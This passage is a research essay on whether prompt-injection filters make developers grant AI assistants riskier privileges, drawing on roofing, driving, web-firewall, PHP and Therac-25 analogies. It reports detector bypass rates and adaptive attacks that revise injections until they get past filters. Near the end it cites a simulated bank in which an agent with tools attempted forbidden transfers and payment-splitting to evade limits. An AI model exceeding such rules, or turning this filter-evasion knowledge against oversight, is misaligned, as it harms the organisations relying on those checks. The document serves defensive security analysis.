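*Because It Can Help Us Maintain Safer Workplaces* (de la Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh, 2023) describes the most detailed recent experiment, in which students standing in for unskilled roofers attached shingles to a real sloping surface while virtual reality made it appear to be 20 feet above the ground. Each student worked under three levels of protection in random order. RoofersCoffeeShop's *Cognitive Bias in Construction* lists the levels as a hard hat, gloves and knee pads; the same gear plus a harness to stop a fall; and all of that plus a guardrail at the roof's edge.

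With more protection, the students stepped closer to the edge, leaned over it and spent longer in places where they could fall. Sensors on their heads and ankles tracked the changes, and risk-taking rose by as much as 55%. The World Economic Forum's *Risk Compensation* reports that workers increased their risk-taking "by 55%", omitting "as much as" and calling the students workers.

Even with the largest increase in risky behaviour, a protection would often leave people safer. If risky behaviour rises by 55% and harm rises in proportion, a protection still helps as long as it prevents more than about 35% of the harm. Suppose the mailbox assistant is given a filter and broader access that raises the possible damage by 55%. Compared with having no filter and narrower access, a filter with a 5% bypass rate would cut the company's expected loss by about 92%, while one with a 90% bypass rate would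 raise it by about 40%.

Developers might react much more strongly than roofers, however. A roofer can lean only so far, and leans a little further each time, but a developer can expand an assistant's access from a single mailbox to every file in the company by changing one setting. Developers may not have the option of increasing privileges by only 55%.

The students also knew that they could not fall. Maheshri and Winston argue that experiments without physical or financial danger remove the trade-off that causes compensation, so they cannot predict how people behave on a real road. The students in the roofing experiment did change their behaviour despite the lack of danger, but the size of the change is hard to trust. They might have been bolder than real roofers because a mistake couldn't hurt them, or they might have had less reason to react to a harness they didn't need.

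De la Garza and colleagues think that risk compensation depends partly on whether people chose the precaution. At one pizza shop, the delivery drivers helped set a goal of stopping completely at 80% of junctions, while at another the managers imposed the same goal. Both groups met it, but only the drivers who had helped set it also began to use their turn signals and seat belts more. Similarly, developers who choose a filter because they are concerned about prompt injection might be more likely to also restrict the assistant's access than those who install one to satisfy a checklist. Restricting access would be the opposite of risk compensation, but a comparison of two shops is weak evidence for this effect.

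### Knowing a protection's limits

The studies so far mostly show changes in behaviour, not whether people misjudged their protection. Research on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front, comes closer to measuring false assurance. In a Swedish simulator study by Nilsson, the system could not detect a stationary queue of traffic. Drivers using it reacted too late and hit the queue more often than drivers without it, even though they had information about its limits. Nilsson attributed this to drivers expecting the system to cope.

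Rudin-Brown and Parker tested 18 drivers on a closed track and asked them to brake when the brake lights of the car ahead came on. With cruise control active, the drivers responded within a safe time about a third less often. In a study by Stanton and colleagues, 4 of 12 drivers hit the car in front when the cruise control failed.

Cruise control takes over part of the driver's job, so it resembles an action classifier more than an input filter. But Nilsson's result suggests that honest documentation may not prevent false assurance. A developer can read that a filter misses some attacks and still treat an email that passes it as safe.

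Warnings about consequences may not help much either. Deckers had people play a video game at different levels of safety and showed some of them messages stressing what they could gain or lose. On some measures but not others, players took more risk when the game was safer, and neither kind of message made a significant difference. De la Garza and colleagues suggest teaching people about risk compensation itself, an approach they say nobody has tested yet.

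### Helmet laws and police reports

Large data sets avoid the artificial setting of an experiment, but they have the same difficulty as Peltzman's projection. Many US states made motorcycle helmets compulsory in the late 1960s, and about half repealed their laws from the late 1970s. The geographer John Adams noticed that deaths then rose by a larger percentage in the states that had kept their laws. He took this as a sign that helmets made riders more reckless, but acknowledged that other researchers had reached the opposite conclusion from the same data.

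Maheshri and Winston make a more general criticism of police accident reports, the main source for much of this research. The reports include only drivers who crashed, so they omit anyone whose seat belt or careful temperament helped them avoid a crash. Crash tests have a different flaw, because they measure how well a belt protects a body in a given collision but not whether the belt led to the collision. Maheshri and Winston consider these flaws fatal, though they admit this is a stringent judgment. They trust data on whole states or regions more, but such data can answer only a few questions.

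Evidence about filters has much the same gaps as crash tests and police reports. A measured bypass rate doesn't measure how people respond to having a filter, and incident reports omit the assistants that never leaked anything.

### Building behind a levee

Drivers and roofers can reverse their choices in seconds, as when a driver sees ice on the road and slows down. A developer's decision to connect an assistant to the company's files lasts for months or years, so the assistant still has that access when a new kind of attack appears.

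Building behind a flood levee is a closer physical parallel. The levee keeps the river out in most years, so people put up houses and factories on the land, and a flood that comes over the top can destroy more than before. Suppose a river used to flood some fields once every ten years, and the levee reduces this to once in a hundred. The break-even factor is then 10, so the expected loss rises if the new buildings make each flood more than ten times as damaging.

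Buildings behind a levee remain even if their owners later learn that the levee is weaker than they thought. Privileges can persist in a similar way. With one change, a developer can withdraw an assistant's permission to send mail, but colleagues who now depend on it will object.

It is also hard to establish whether levees lead people to build behind them. Governments have most reason to build levees where there is already a lot to protect, or where they expect a town to grow, so dense building behind a levee may have little to do with people feeling safe. Similarly, developers may have decided to give a model wide privileges before they added a filter.

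### Computer users

Writers on computer security have long assumed that risk compensation applies there too. *The Psychology of Security*, an article in the magazine Communications of the ACM, suggests, without offering data, that someone who has just installed a personal firewall may be more likely to leave the computer online all the time. It also recommends that security products tell users when they have stopped a threat, so that users see the benefit. By Hedlund's first condition, these messages could also encourage compensation.

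In their review, Renaud and Warkentin found no compelling evidence for risk homeostasis in either safety or security. They conclude that no study could isolate the effect while being both realistic and ethical. A realistic test would have to let people endanger their own data, which an ethics board would be unlikely to allow. If the researchers remove the danger, participants may treat the task as a game to win. Another difficulty is that Wilde's theory assumes people can judge risk fairly accurately, which few can do for computer attacks.

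In a survey of 176 people by Zhang and colleagues, respondents who thought their technical protection was strong reported weaker intentions to follow their organisation's security policies. This looks like risk compensation, but the survey didn't measure behaviour, and perceived protection seemed to affect intentions by changing how much control people felt they had. In another study, people were more willing to use credit cards online because they knew their bank would refund fraudulent charges, which is also risk compensation and probably sensible.

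In *Risk Compensation in Home-User Computer Security Behavior*, Pearman, Kumar and colleagues, based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, asked whether antivirus software leads people to neglect other precautions. To study what people actually did, they drew on a project that had monitored more than 200 Windows users for over a year. They also surveyed 114 of its participants and 135 people recruited online.

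People with antivirus software were more likely to have turned off system updates completely and to say they delayed or declined updates, but neither difference was statistically significant. The only significant result was that they were more likely to have had a virus in the past (p = 0.001). Risk compensation could explain this, but so could the more ordinary habit of buying protection after an infection.

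Some of the written answers also suggest that people may have chosen protection to suit risky habits they already had. One participant liked to "poke around on the Internet" and needed something to clean up afterwards. Another considered antivirus software necessary because working online meant visiting many untrusted sites. The findings are preliminary, and the researchers called for larger samples.

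### The missing experiment on developers

No known experiment has compared how many privileges developers grant with and without an input filter. The test with 1,053 paid testers was about people approving an agent's commands, which is a different decision from granting it privileges.

Such an experiment should be easier than the ones Renaud and Warkentin had in mind. They wanted to test whether people hold to a fixed level of risk, but nobody can observe that level directly. The claim about filters requires only that developers grant more access than they otherwise would, and an assistant's configuration records what they granted. The developers could work for an invented company with invented files, so no attack would harm anyone. The researchers could pay a bonus for a useful assistant and deduct from it if a test attack succeeded, so that the developers had something to lose.

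The earlier studies suggest some refinements. Given the go-kart results, researchers could include both developers who have the filter from the start and developers who first build the assistant without it and then receive it. Given the Canadian brake experiment, they could show a sales demonstration to only some of the developers. They could also ask every developer to estimate the bypass rate before choosing any privileges. Comparing the estimates with the filter's measured rate would separate developers who knowingly accepted more risk from those who misjudged the filter.

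## Web application firewalls and earlier software protections

Websites had a similar problem long before language models did. An ordinary network firewall has to let visitors' messages through to a public website and usually cannot examine their contents, so it will deliver a database command typed into a search box. A web application firewall checks each message before the site's code handles it, then blocks it, passes it or raises an alert. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for companies that handle payment cards, describes two ways of doing this in its guidance *Application Reviews and Web Application Firewalls Clarified* (2008). A block-list stops messages that match known attacks and passes the rest, while an allow-list passes only messages that fit a definition of acceptable input.

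A web application firewall with a block-list closely resembles an input filter. Both screen text by its appearance before it reaches a program that may mishandle it. Both can block harmless text, and the council warns that a string that looks like an attack may be valid for a particular website.

### WhiteHat's survey

If filters make developers careless, sites behind a firewall should have more flaws in their code. WhiteHat Security, a company that scanned customers' websites for flaws, surveyed its customers about their security practices in February 2013 and matched the answers of 76 organizations to its scan results. The table shows how organizations that answered yes to each question compared with those that answered no, according to WhiteHat's *Website Security Statistics Report* (2013).

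| Organizations that had | Share of respondents | Serious flaws | Time to fix them | Share of flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A web application firewall | 55% | 11% more | 8% slower | 7% lower |
| A central library of security code | 53% | 64% more | 27% slower | 9% higher |
| Automated analysis of their source code | 39% | 15% more | 26% slower | 4% lower |
| Security training for programmers | 57% | 40% fewer | 59% faster | 12% lower |
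| A past breach through a website flaw | 23% | 51% fewer | 18% faster | 4% higher |

WhiteHat Security offers two explanations for the firewall result. Organizations with poor security may have recently bought firewalls because of it, in which case the flaws came first. Or the buyers may have misused the firewalls or trusted them too much, which would be false assurance. The survey recorded the state of each firewall but not when it was bought, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

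The last row of the table shows how misleading such comparisons can be. Organizations that had suffered a breach had about half as many flaws as the others, but having more flaws doesn't protect a website. WhiteHat suspects that companies take security more seriously after a breach. Security problems may have led some companies to fix their code and others to buy a firewall.

The results for other protections also count against blaming firewalls in particular. A central library gives every programmer the same code for tasks such as logging users in and checking input. It is closer to a repair than to a filter, but it was associated with far more flaws than a firewall was. WhiteHat again suggests overconfidence, with programmers wrongly believing that the controls were complete and switched on. That is possible, but larger companies with more complicated websites might also be more likely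 to have both central libraries and many flaws. WhiteHat could have compared organizations by size but chose not to in this report.

In its later discussion of firewalls, WhiteHat suggests that many weren't blocking anything, that their rules didn't match the sites' actual flaws, or that too few people were managing them. It doesn't mention overconfidence. The survey gives some support to the first suggestion. About a third of organizations had a firewall that actively blocked attacks, and roughly two in five firewall owners had one that didn't. This matters because WhiteHat counted a flaw as resolved if a firewall rule protected against it, so a well-run firewall should have improved an organization's figures even if the programmers fixed nothing.

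Even if firewalls did cause the extra flaws, the effect would be small. A firewall that led to 11% more flaws would still reduce a company's expected loss if it stopped more than about 10% of attacks, assuming that the loss is proportional to the number of flaws. WhiteHat found that organizations with and without firewalls avoided breaches about equally well, but only about 17 of the 76 had suffered one, too few to detect a modest benefit or harm.

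WhiteHat also had a commercial interest in the answer. It sold scanning, which the payment-card rules of the time accepted as an alternative to a firewall, and it opens its report by arguing that companies need more secure software, "NOT more security software". But it also recommends firewalls to companies whose managers put new features ahead of repairs, and SecurityWeek had earlier covered a report in which WhiteHat credited firewalls with a positive impact. The small sample and the missing purchase dates are bigger problems than WhiteHat's commercial interest.

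### The payment-card rule

Under the 2008 version of Requirement 6.6, the payment-card rules let a company put a firewall in front of its public web applications instead of having them assessed for flaws by hand or with scanning tools. The PCI Security Standards Council thought that doing both was ideal but accepted that this might cost too much. It added that companies with a firewall still had to develop software securely, under a separate requirement.

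According to SC Media's *Good web application security requires multiple approaches*, some people asked whether a firewall removed the need to write secure web applications, and parts of the security industry boasted that a firewall was the best way to comply.

A company can install a firewall instead of fixing its code without feeling any safer. WhiteHat's customers named compliance as their main reason for fixing flaws, narrowly ahead of reducing risk, and also as their main reason for leaving flaws unfixed. WhiteHat attributes this to compliance-driven security teams doing only what the rules require. Such a team might install a firewall and neglect the code even though it knows exactly how weak the firewall is. This neglect would look the same as neglect caused by false assurance, but better information about the firewall would not change it.

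The old either/or requirement ended on March 31, 2025. *How should PCI DSS v4.x requirements noted as superseded by another requirement...*, an FAQ entry from the PCI Security Standards Council, confirms that companies must now have an automated tool that detects and prevents attacks on their public web applications. The standard also requires companies to review all custom software for flaws before release, according to the copy published by WithPCI. CRS (2025), an open-source project that writes firewall rules, describes the firewall's job as blocking known attacks where developers have not yet changed the code.

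The current standard therefore treats a firewall as an addition to secure code. It still allows some weak firewalls, since the tool may raise an alert instead of blocking an attack, as long as somebody investigates immediately. A rule for AI agents could likewise require an input filter in addition to narrow privileges, or it could let companies choose between the two. Giving them the choice would encourage them to add a filter and grant broader privileges, as the claim about filters predicts, whatever developers believed about the filter.

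### PHP's magic quotes

PHP, a programming language for websites, gave many developers an automatic protection that they never chose. The feature, called magic quotes, altered incoming text to make it safer to put in a database command. Suppose a script looks up a customer by placing the name between two apostrophes in a command. If the customer is called O'Brien, the apostrophe in the name ends the text early, and the database reads "Brien" as part of the command. An attacker can type an apostrophe followed by a command of their own. Magic quotes put a backslash before each apostrophe so that the database treated it as an ordinary character.

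PHP did this before the developer's script ran. Olson (2008), in *Magical Quotes in PHP*, notes that the feature was still on by default in version 5.2. Some developers thought it solved the problem. Willison (2002), in *PHP immune to SQL injection attacks*, relayed a comment from a web developers' forum that the feature made PHP "virtually immune" by default.

The security writer Chris Shiflett (2005) argued in *Magic Quotes* that the feature did more harm than good, because its escaping was not thorough enough to count as a safeguard and it also hid mistakes. A customer name like O'Brien would normally cause a database error, which shows the developer that the script handles text unsafely. Magic quotes prevent that error, so the developer may never learn to prepare text properly, and the script stays open to attacks that the backslashes don't stop.

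Shiflett offered no measurements, and the PHP manual is more positive about the feature, saying it helped a few beginners "blissfully and unknowingly" write more secure code. Both could be right, since the feature could give some protection to beginners who would have ignored the error but hide a useful warning from those who would have investigated it.

An input filter could hide a model's weakness in the same way. If a developer tests the mailbox assistant with ten hostile emails and the platform's built-in filter blocks them all, the developer might conclude that the model itself resists prompt injection. The developer could avoid this mistake by repeating the test with the filter off.

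Beginners who didn't know they were protected don't meet Hedlund's condition of noticing the protection, but people can depend on a protection without noticing it. In *Magic Quotes in PHP, the Finalé*, PHP contributor Convissor (2011) warned that some people were relying on magic quotes without realising it, so turning the feature off without a clear warning would open security holes.

PHP's developers removed magic quotes mainly because the feature was a nuisance. At a meeting in November 2005, whose minutes appear in PHP (2006), they objected that a script could not control the setting. According to the PHP manual, code also had to work with the setting on or off, altering all incoming text wasted time, and stray backslashes turned up in places such as emails. These reasons don't include false assurance, but the developers did raise that concern at the same meeting about safe_mode, a feature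 that restricted the files a script could open. They agreed to remove safe_mode because its name "gives the wrong signals" and because programs could always find ways around it.

Removing a protection that people depend on is slow. PHP's developers decided in 2005 to drop magic quotes, were still debating how to do it in 2011, and removed the feature in version 5.4. WordPress, a popular system for building websites, instead added the same backslashes itself. David's message to a WordPress developers' mailing list, *Enforced magic quotes?*, quotes the WordPress documentation as saying that too much code "has come to rely on the quotes being there". WordPress' *Remove magic quote functions* records a later clean-up that deleted the check for PHP's old setting but kept WordPress's own escaping.

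### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a machine that treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays, is the clearest case of designers giving up hard limits and trusting software. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had earlier helped build the Therac-20, which had independent circuits to monitor the beam and mechanical interlocks to prevent unsafe operation. Leveson and Turner (1993) report in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that AECL gave more of this work to software in the Therac-25 and decided not to duplicate all the hardware protections.

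Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses, which caused deaths and serious injuries. Only eleven of the machines were in use. The manufacturer, AECL, recalled them in 1987 for changes that included hardware safeguards against software errors.

The Therac-20 serves roughly as a comparison group. It contained the same software error that Leveson and Turner connect to the deaths of patients in Tyler, Texas, but its interlocks limited the consequences and nobody was hurt. Nobody recognised the error until after the accidents with the newer Therac-25. The interlocks had protected patients so well that they also concealed the error, much as magic quotes concealed unsafe scripts.

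AECL was also overconfident about safety. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the number. In February 1986, after patients in Georgia, Ontario and Washington state had received overdoses, AECL told the Washington clinic that an overdose was impossible.

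It is harder to show that this confidence led AECL to leave out the interlocks. Leveson and Turner say that companies drop hardware protections either because they don't think them worth the expense or because they trust software more, and a company could have both reasons. They also warn against attributing the accidents to any single cause. And the Therac-25's software ran the machine as well as guarding it, unlike a filter added to an existing machine, so the case is better evidence about removing hard limits than about what people do after buying a separate protection.

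Looking back on the accidents after 30 years, Leveson writes in *The Therac-25* that software still often replaces hardware backups and interlocks in medical devices, aircraft and nuclear power plants.

### From SQL injection to prompt injection

A developer can fix SQL injection with a prepared statement. The program sends the database a command with a blank where the customer's name belongs, then sends the name separately. Because the database has already parsed the command, it treats whatever arrives in the blank as data. Willison (2010) answered the question *In what circumstances should one use “magic quotes” in PHP?* with "Absolutely never" and recommended prepared statements or a library that handles the text correctly.

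A web application firewall rule can protect a site temporarily while developers fix the underlying flaw. WhiteHat found that organizations took an average of 196 days to fix an SQL injection flaw. At least some of these flaws do get fixed. The share of websites in WhiteHat's data with such a flaw fell from 11% in 2011 to 7% in 2012.

Prompt injection has no general equivalent of the prepared statement, and if David C is right to doubt that it ever will, the weakness behind the mailbox assistant's filter is permanent. An allow-list is also little help, because although a website can require a year of birth to be four digits, an email can contain almost anything, including innocent instructions.

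The lack of a fix makes a filter both more useful and riskier to rely on. A web developer who trusts a firewall may put off a repair that would have solved the problem. The assistant's developer has no such repair to make, but can neglect to limit the assistant's tools and data. Those limits serve the same purpose as the Therac-20's interlocks.

Web firewalls are also a poor guide to how much a filter might lead developers to widen an assistant's privileges, so WhiteHat's 11% can't be used to predict it. Programmers usually leave flaws in a website through oversight or lack of time, and those flaws expose data the site already held. Giving an assistant access to all company files is a deliberate choice that puts more data at risk. AECL's decision to leave out interlocks is a closer match, but it was one decision by one company, made partly to save money.

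## Measured bypass rates of injection detectors

Researchers have measured bypass rates from 1% to 97% across many injection detectors, depending on which attacks they used. A bypass rate of 1% gives a break-even factor of 100, so a developer can widen an assistant's access considerably before cancelling the filter's benefit. At 97%, almost any widening cancels it. The number of tries testers allow an attacker can matter as much as the choice of attacks.

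### How researchers score a detector

Testers run a detector on a mixture of attacks and harmless texts, then count the attacks it misses and the harmless texts it flags. Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, so a detector with 94% recall has a 6% bypass rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Many papers report a single score, F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged texts that are attacks. A perfect detector has an F1 of 1.

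Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the AI company Perplexity, present a large recent test of injection detectors in *BrowseSafe++*. The test contains 38,675 pairs of web pages. The pages in each pair are identical except that one carries an injection, so a detector can't score well just by learning that attacked pages tend to cover different subjects. The team also trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on some of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

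With the pages formatted as Markdown, a simplified text format, BrowseSafe-Guard had an F1 of 0.93, missing about 6% of the attacks and flagging 7.4% of the harmless pages. A higher threshold reduced false alarms to 0.9% but raised the bypass rate to about 16%. The break-even factor fell from 16 to 6, but a developer comparing detectors by F1 would hardly notice the change, because F1 fell only from 0.93 to 0.91.

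F1 also depends on how common attacks are in the test. Half of these pages contain one, a far higher share than in an ordinary mailbox. If only one page in 1,000 did, the same detector at its original threshold would have an F1 of about 0.02, because nearly all its alarms would be false.

The team started with about 1.1 million distinct pages that a working browser agent had read and that either the agent's existing classifier or a list of text patterns had flagged. Three large models judged only 5.3% of these pages to be real attempts to redirect an agent, which suggests that false alarms are common in practice. This method also makes the detectors in the test look better than they are, because the collection excludes real attacks that both the classifier and the patterns missed, and those probably include the attacks that are hardest to detect.

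Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, looked for a threshold that would keep both missed attacks and false alarms low. One detector with an F1 above 0.98 on familiar material flagged about a third of the harmless prompts in a set on security-related subjects. None of the three detectors they trained could, at any threshold they tried, keep F1 at 0.95 or better while flagging at most 10% of those prompts. They chose difficult prompts, so ordinary email should cause fewer false alarms. But a company whose staff often write about security would have a strong reason to raise the threshold or leave the filter in recording mode.

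### One detector, many bypass rates

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three publicly downloadable detectors: one from the security company ProtectAI and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in a standard collection, then kept it fixed while changing the attacks. The table shows the resulting bypass rates. Jailbreaks are prompts that users write to try to get a model to break its own rules.

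| Type of attack | ProtectAI | Prompt Guard 2, larger | Prompt Guard 2, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 14% | 1% | 8% |
| Direct injections | 55% | 53% | 84% |
| Indirect injections that add scams or misinformation | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Indirect injections that change what the model does | 69% | 69% | 97% |

The larger Prompt Guard has a break-even factor of about 100 for jailbreaks and 1.4 for the attacks in the bottom row. Jailbreaks are close to what these detectors were built to catch, but the main threat to the mailbox assistant is indirect injection. The samples for the two indirect types are fairly small, at 60 and 150 attacks. False alarm rates also changed in the indirect tests, where ProtectAI's detector flagged 40% of the harmless documents.

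A high bypass rate would matter less if the missed attacks were mostly weak, so Biswas ran the indirect injections on two small open models with no other protection. A little over 40% of them worked, and attacks that the two better detectors had missed worked about as often as those they had caught. Those detectors therefore let through between 53% and 68% of the working attacks.

Biswas's headline result is that when these detectors miss an attack, they rate it as at least 99% likely to be safe. This is partly because keeping false alarms at 1% required thresholds between 0.004 and 0.028, so any attack that passed had to look at least 97% safe. The scores are still worrying. The larger Prompt Guard gave the attacks in the bottom row an average score of about 0.003, and a developer who reads the score as a probability would conclude that such an email is almost certainly harmless. At a more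 ordinary threshold such as 0.5, the detector would miss at least as many attacks.

A standard statistical check, which compares a detector's scores with how often attacks really occur, might not show a developer that the detector scores attacks poorly. On the scam and misinformation test, the larger Prompt Guard had an error of only 0.06, which normally counts as good, but its error on the attacks alone was 0.91. The overall error was low because harmless documents, most of which the detector scored correctly, greatly outnumbered attacks.

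Bypass rates also vary with the kind of text around the attack. One of Shire and Kim's detectors caught nearly every attack in most subject areas but only 43.5% of those in programming text. The independent researcher Munirathinam (2026) reports a larger drop in *Beyond Pattern Matching*. His detector had a perfect F1 of 1.000 on his own artificial test set but caught no attacks in 50 new business documents, for an F1 of 0.000.

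Attacks also change over time. Chen and colleagues dated the injections in their collection and found that one common type grew from 21% of new injections in late 2025 to 35% in the third quarter of 2026. A vendor's year-old bypass rate may reflect attacks that have since become less common.

### Attackers who keep trying

All the tests described so far used fixed sets of attacks, which don't change in response to the detector. An adaptive attack is harder to stop because the attacker revises it after each failure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to break 12 recent defences, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Earlier that year, Zhan and colleagues had bypassed eight published defences against indirect injection more than half the time,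 according to Munirathinam.

BrowseSafe++ compares the same agent with and without an input filter. The agent ran on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and attempted 1,024 tasks on attacked pages in a sealed-off environment. With the filter, BrowseSafe-Guard checked each page first and replaced any it flagged with a notice. The attacker began with the original injection. After each failure, software revised the injection using feedback from the attempt, for up to 64 attempts in all.

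BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 94.53% of the pages that carried the original injections, which gives a bypass rate of about 5.5% and a break-even factor of about 18. The table shows how often the attacks achieved their goals.

| Attempts allowed | Success without the detector | Success with the detector | Break-even factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original injection) | 4.00% of tasks | 1.37% of tasks | 2.9 |
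| 8 | 78.91% | 60.35% | 1.3 |
| 64 | 93.55% | 84.18% | 1.1 |

The factors of 18 and 1.1 are both correct, but they measure different things. The factor of 18 comes from the share of fixed pages that passed the detector, whether or not the injection on them would have worked. The factor of 1.1 comes from the share of tasks on which at least one of up to 64 attempts worked. The first is more relevant to a company that faces one unrevised attack from each of many strangers, and the second to a company whose contracts one determined person is trying to get.

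Even for a single attempt, the detector reduced successful attacks by a factor of 2.9 rather than 18. The original injections succeeded on 41 tasks without the detector and 14 with it. If it had stopped attacks that would otherwise have succeeded as reliably as it stopped injected pages in general, only about two would have succeeded. The detector may have been worse at catching those attacks, though these are small numbers. A few attacks also achieve their goals despite being blocked, for example when the goal is to disrupt the task.

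The results also show how much attackers gain by learning from failed attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5.5% chance of passing the detector, an attacker would succeed within eight attempts at most 36% of the time, but the measured rate was 60%. When attackers adapt less well, assuming independence can overestimate their success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from the security firm Gray Swan, in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Independent attempts would have reached 99% by the hundredth, so some situations evidently resist repeated attacks.

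BrowseSafe-Guard slowed the attacker down. The average number of attempts rose from about 10 to 17, counting each complete failure as 64. That could be enough to deter someone who has to pay for each attempt or who might get caught. But the detector also interfered with ordinary work. In a run with no attacks, the agent completed 97.85% of its tasks without the detector and 91.21% with it, a loss of 68 tasks. By comparison, the detector prevented 96 successful attacks when the attacker was allowed 64 attempts.

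The determined attacker in the test is probably stronger than most real ones. After each failure, the software could examine what the agent had done and try again from the same starting point, while somebody emailing a company may never learn why an attack failed. But the 94.53% figure favors the detector, because the team trained it on pages from the same collection. Most real situations likely fall between these two results.

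Suppose a developer reads that BrowseSafe-Guard blocks 94.53% of attacks and therefore gives the mailbox assistant enough access to do five times as much damage. At that block rate, the expected loss should fall by about 73%. Against an attacker who has 64 attempts and needs only one success to do all the harm, it would rise to about 4.5 times its original level. The developer would have false assurance despite reading the published rate correctly, because that rate does not measure how often such an attacker succeeds.

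### Cheap filters and stronger models

A filter can still be worth having for the attacks it stops. Many real attackers put the same text where any agent might read it and never find out who blocked it. Against the original injections, which mostly came from live websites, BrowseSafe-Guard cut successful attacks by about two thirds. It costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages on a rented processor and checks a Markdown page in about a tenth of a second.

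A separate check can also help a capable model. Chen and colleagues had 15 models carry out tasks on attacked pages and separately asked them whether each page contained an injection. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged it in the separate test. A model that follows an injection during a task may therefore still recognise it when asked only to check for attacks. However, several of the strongest models also flagged more than a tenth of the harmless pages.

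The strongest evidence on the other side comes from newer models. In July 2026, Anthropic published attack success rates in its system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The company used an attack tool from Gray Swan on 40 programming scenarios, with 200 attempts at each, and repeated the test with its input filter switched on. The table gives the results for two models without extended reasoning.

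| Model and protection | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, no filter | 17.44% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, input filter | 4.11% | 26 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5, no filter | 0.41% | 8 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5, input filter | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |

For Opus 4.8, the break-even factor is 4.2 if each successful attempt does separate harm, but 1.5 if an attacker needs only one success in a scenario. For Opus 5, it is about 2 in both cases. The filter helped both models, even against repeated attempts, but switching from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 helped far more. Per attempt, unfiltered Opus 5 was more than 40 times as resistant as unfiltered Opus 4.8 and about ten times as resistant as filtered Opus 4.8.

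A developer who gives Opus 5 more access than Opus 4.8 might be responding sensibly to a better model. Anyone who noticed only the application's input filter would see the decision as risk compensation. The model's improvement may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because the attack tool was refined on these scenarios against earlier models, and one refined against Opus 5 might do better.

The same filter gave less protection when the agent operated a computer through its screen. With or without the filter, at least one attack succeeded in 1 of 14 scenarios against Opus 5 and in 9 of 14 against Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning. The system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, also showed modest protection on this kind of task. VentureBeat reports that attackers with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them, a break-even factor of 1.4.

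Anthropic got its best results by combining an input filter with an action classifier. In 129 browser scenarios with ten attempts each, attackers broke Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning in 81 scenarios when it had no safeguards and in only one when it had both. No attacks on Opus 5 succeeded with both in place. Anthropic points out that an attack has to defeat the two layers separately. The company didn't report how much of the improvement came from the filter alone, so the results support using several layers but give developers little evidence about relying on a single one.

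Combining detectors can also catch attacks that one of them misses. Munirathinam adapted an attack to one of his detectors and cut that detector's detection rate from 100% to zero, but his full set of detectors still caught all 20 adapted attacks. This is encouraging for developers who combine filters that work in different ways, but the attacks targeted only one detector. An attacker who knew about the whole set could try to evade all of it.

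A check outside the model did even better in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers nine combinations of defences and more than 20,000 adaptive attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary program code checked the model's answers before a user received them, there were no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The attackers were looking for a few planted secrets, which are much easier to check for than every confidential sentence in a company's files, so the same approach might not protect the mailbox assistant's contracts as well.

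On its page about prompt injection defences, Anthropic reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with the company's original safeguards and 1.4% with its improved ones. The break-even factor was therefore about 1.05 with the original safeguards and 5.7 with the improved ones. A developer who knew only that the browser agent had safeguards could not have known which factor applied.

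Developers also cannot easily compare models from different companies. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's only published figure for GPT-5.5 is a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks. In BrowseSafe++, the original injections succeeded against GPT-5.5 on 0.49% of tasks, but revised ones did so on 65%.

### Why a quiet record misleads

Few developers run adaptive attacks against their own applications. More often, they watch for incidents, but an assistant can go a long time without one because nobody skilled has attacked it. The original injections in BrowseSafe++ succeeded on 0.59% of tasks against the model Kimi K2 and 2.05% against Claude Sonnet 5, so Kimi K2 looked safer. The revised injections succeeded on 95% of tasks against Kimi K2 and 31% against Sonnet 5.

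Willison (2026) thinks that AI companies' training against injection makes attacks much harder. He still advises against using a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts don't rule out success by a more sophisticated attacker. If all future attacks resembled those 6,000, we could be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1 in 2,000, but that estimate doesn't cover attackers with better methods.

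Users may not notice a successful attack either. In the BrowseSafe++ test with the detector, 194 attacks changed something, such as a file or a message. In 182 of those cases, the agent also finished the user's task. An employee who asked the mailbox assistant about a delivery date could get the right answer while the assistant also forwarded a contract.

Counting only completed harm can hide how often a model tries to do something forbidden. In March 2026, Yu, Carroll and Bentley tested models in a simulated bank (*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*). The rules prohibited transfers over $1,000 and splitting larger payments to get around that limit. The test involved no attacker and no input filter. Without tools, Llama 3.1 never proposed breaking the rules.

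On tasks that required some arithmetic, Llama 3.1 with tools attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases when the software blocked such transfers. In a separate run where the software allowed them, it completed forbidden transfers in 41% of cases. Because the percentages come from different runs, they don't show that half of the attempts failed on their own. Yu and colleagues attribute the gap to constraints on execution, but that doesn't explain why the rate was lower when nothing blocked the transfers. The results cover only one fairly old model and one kind of task.

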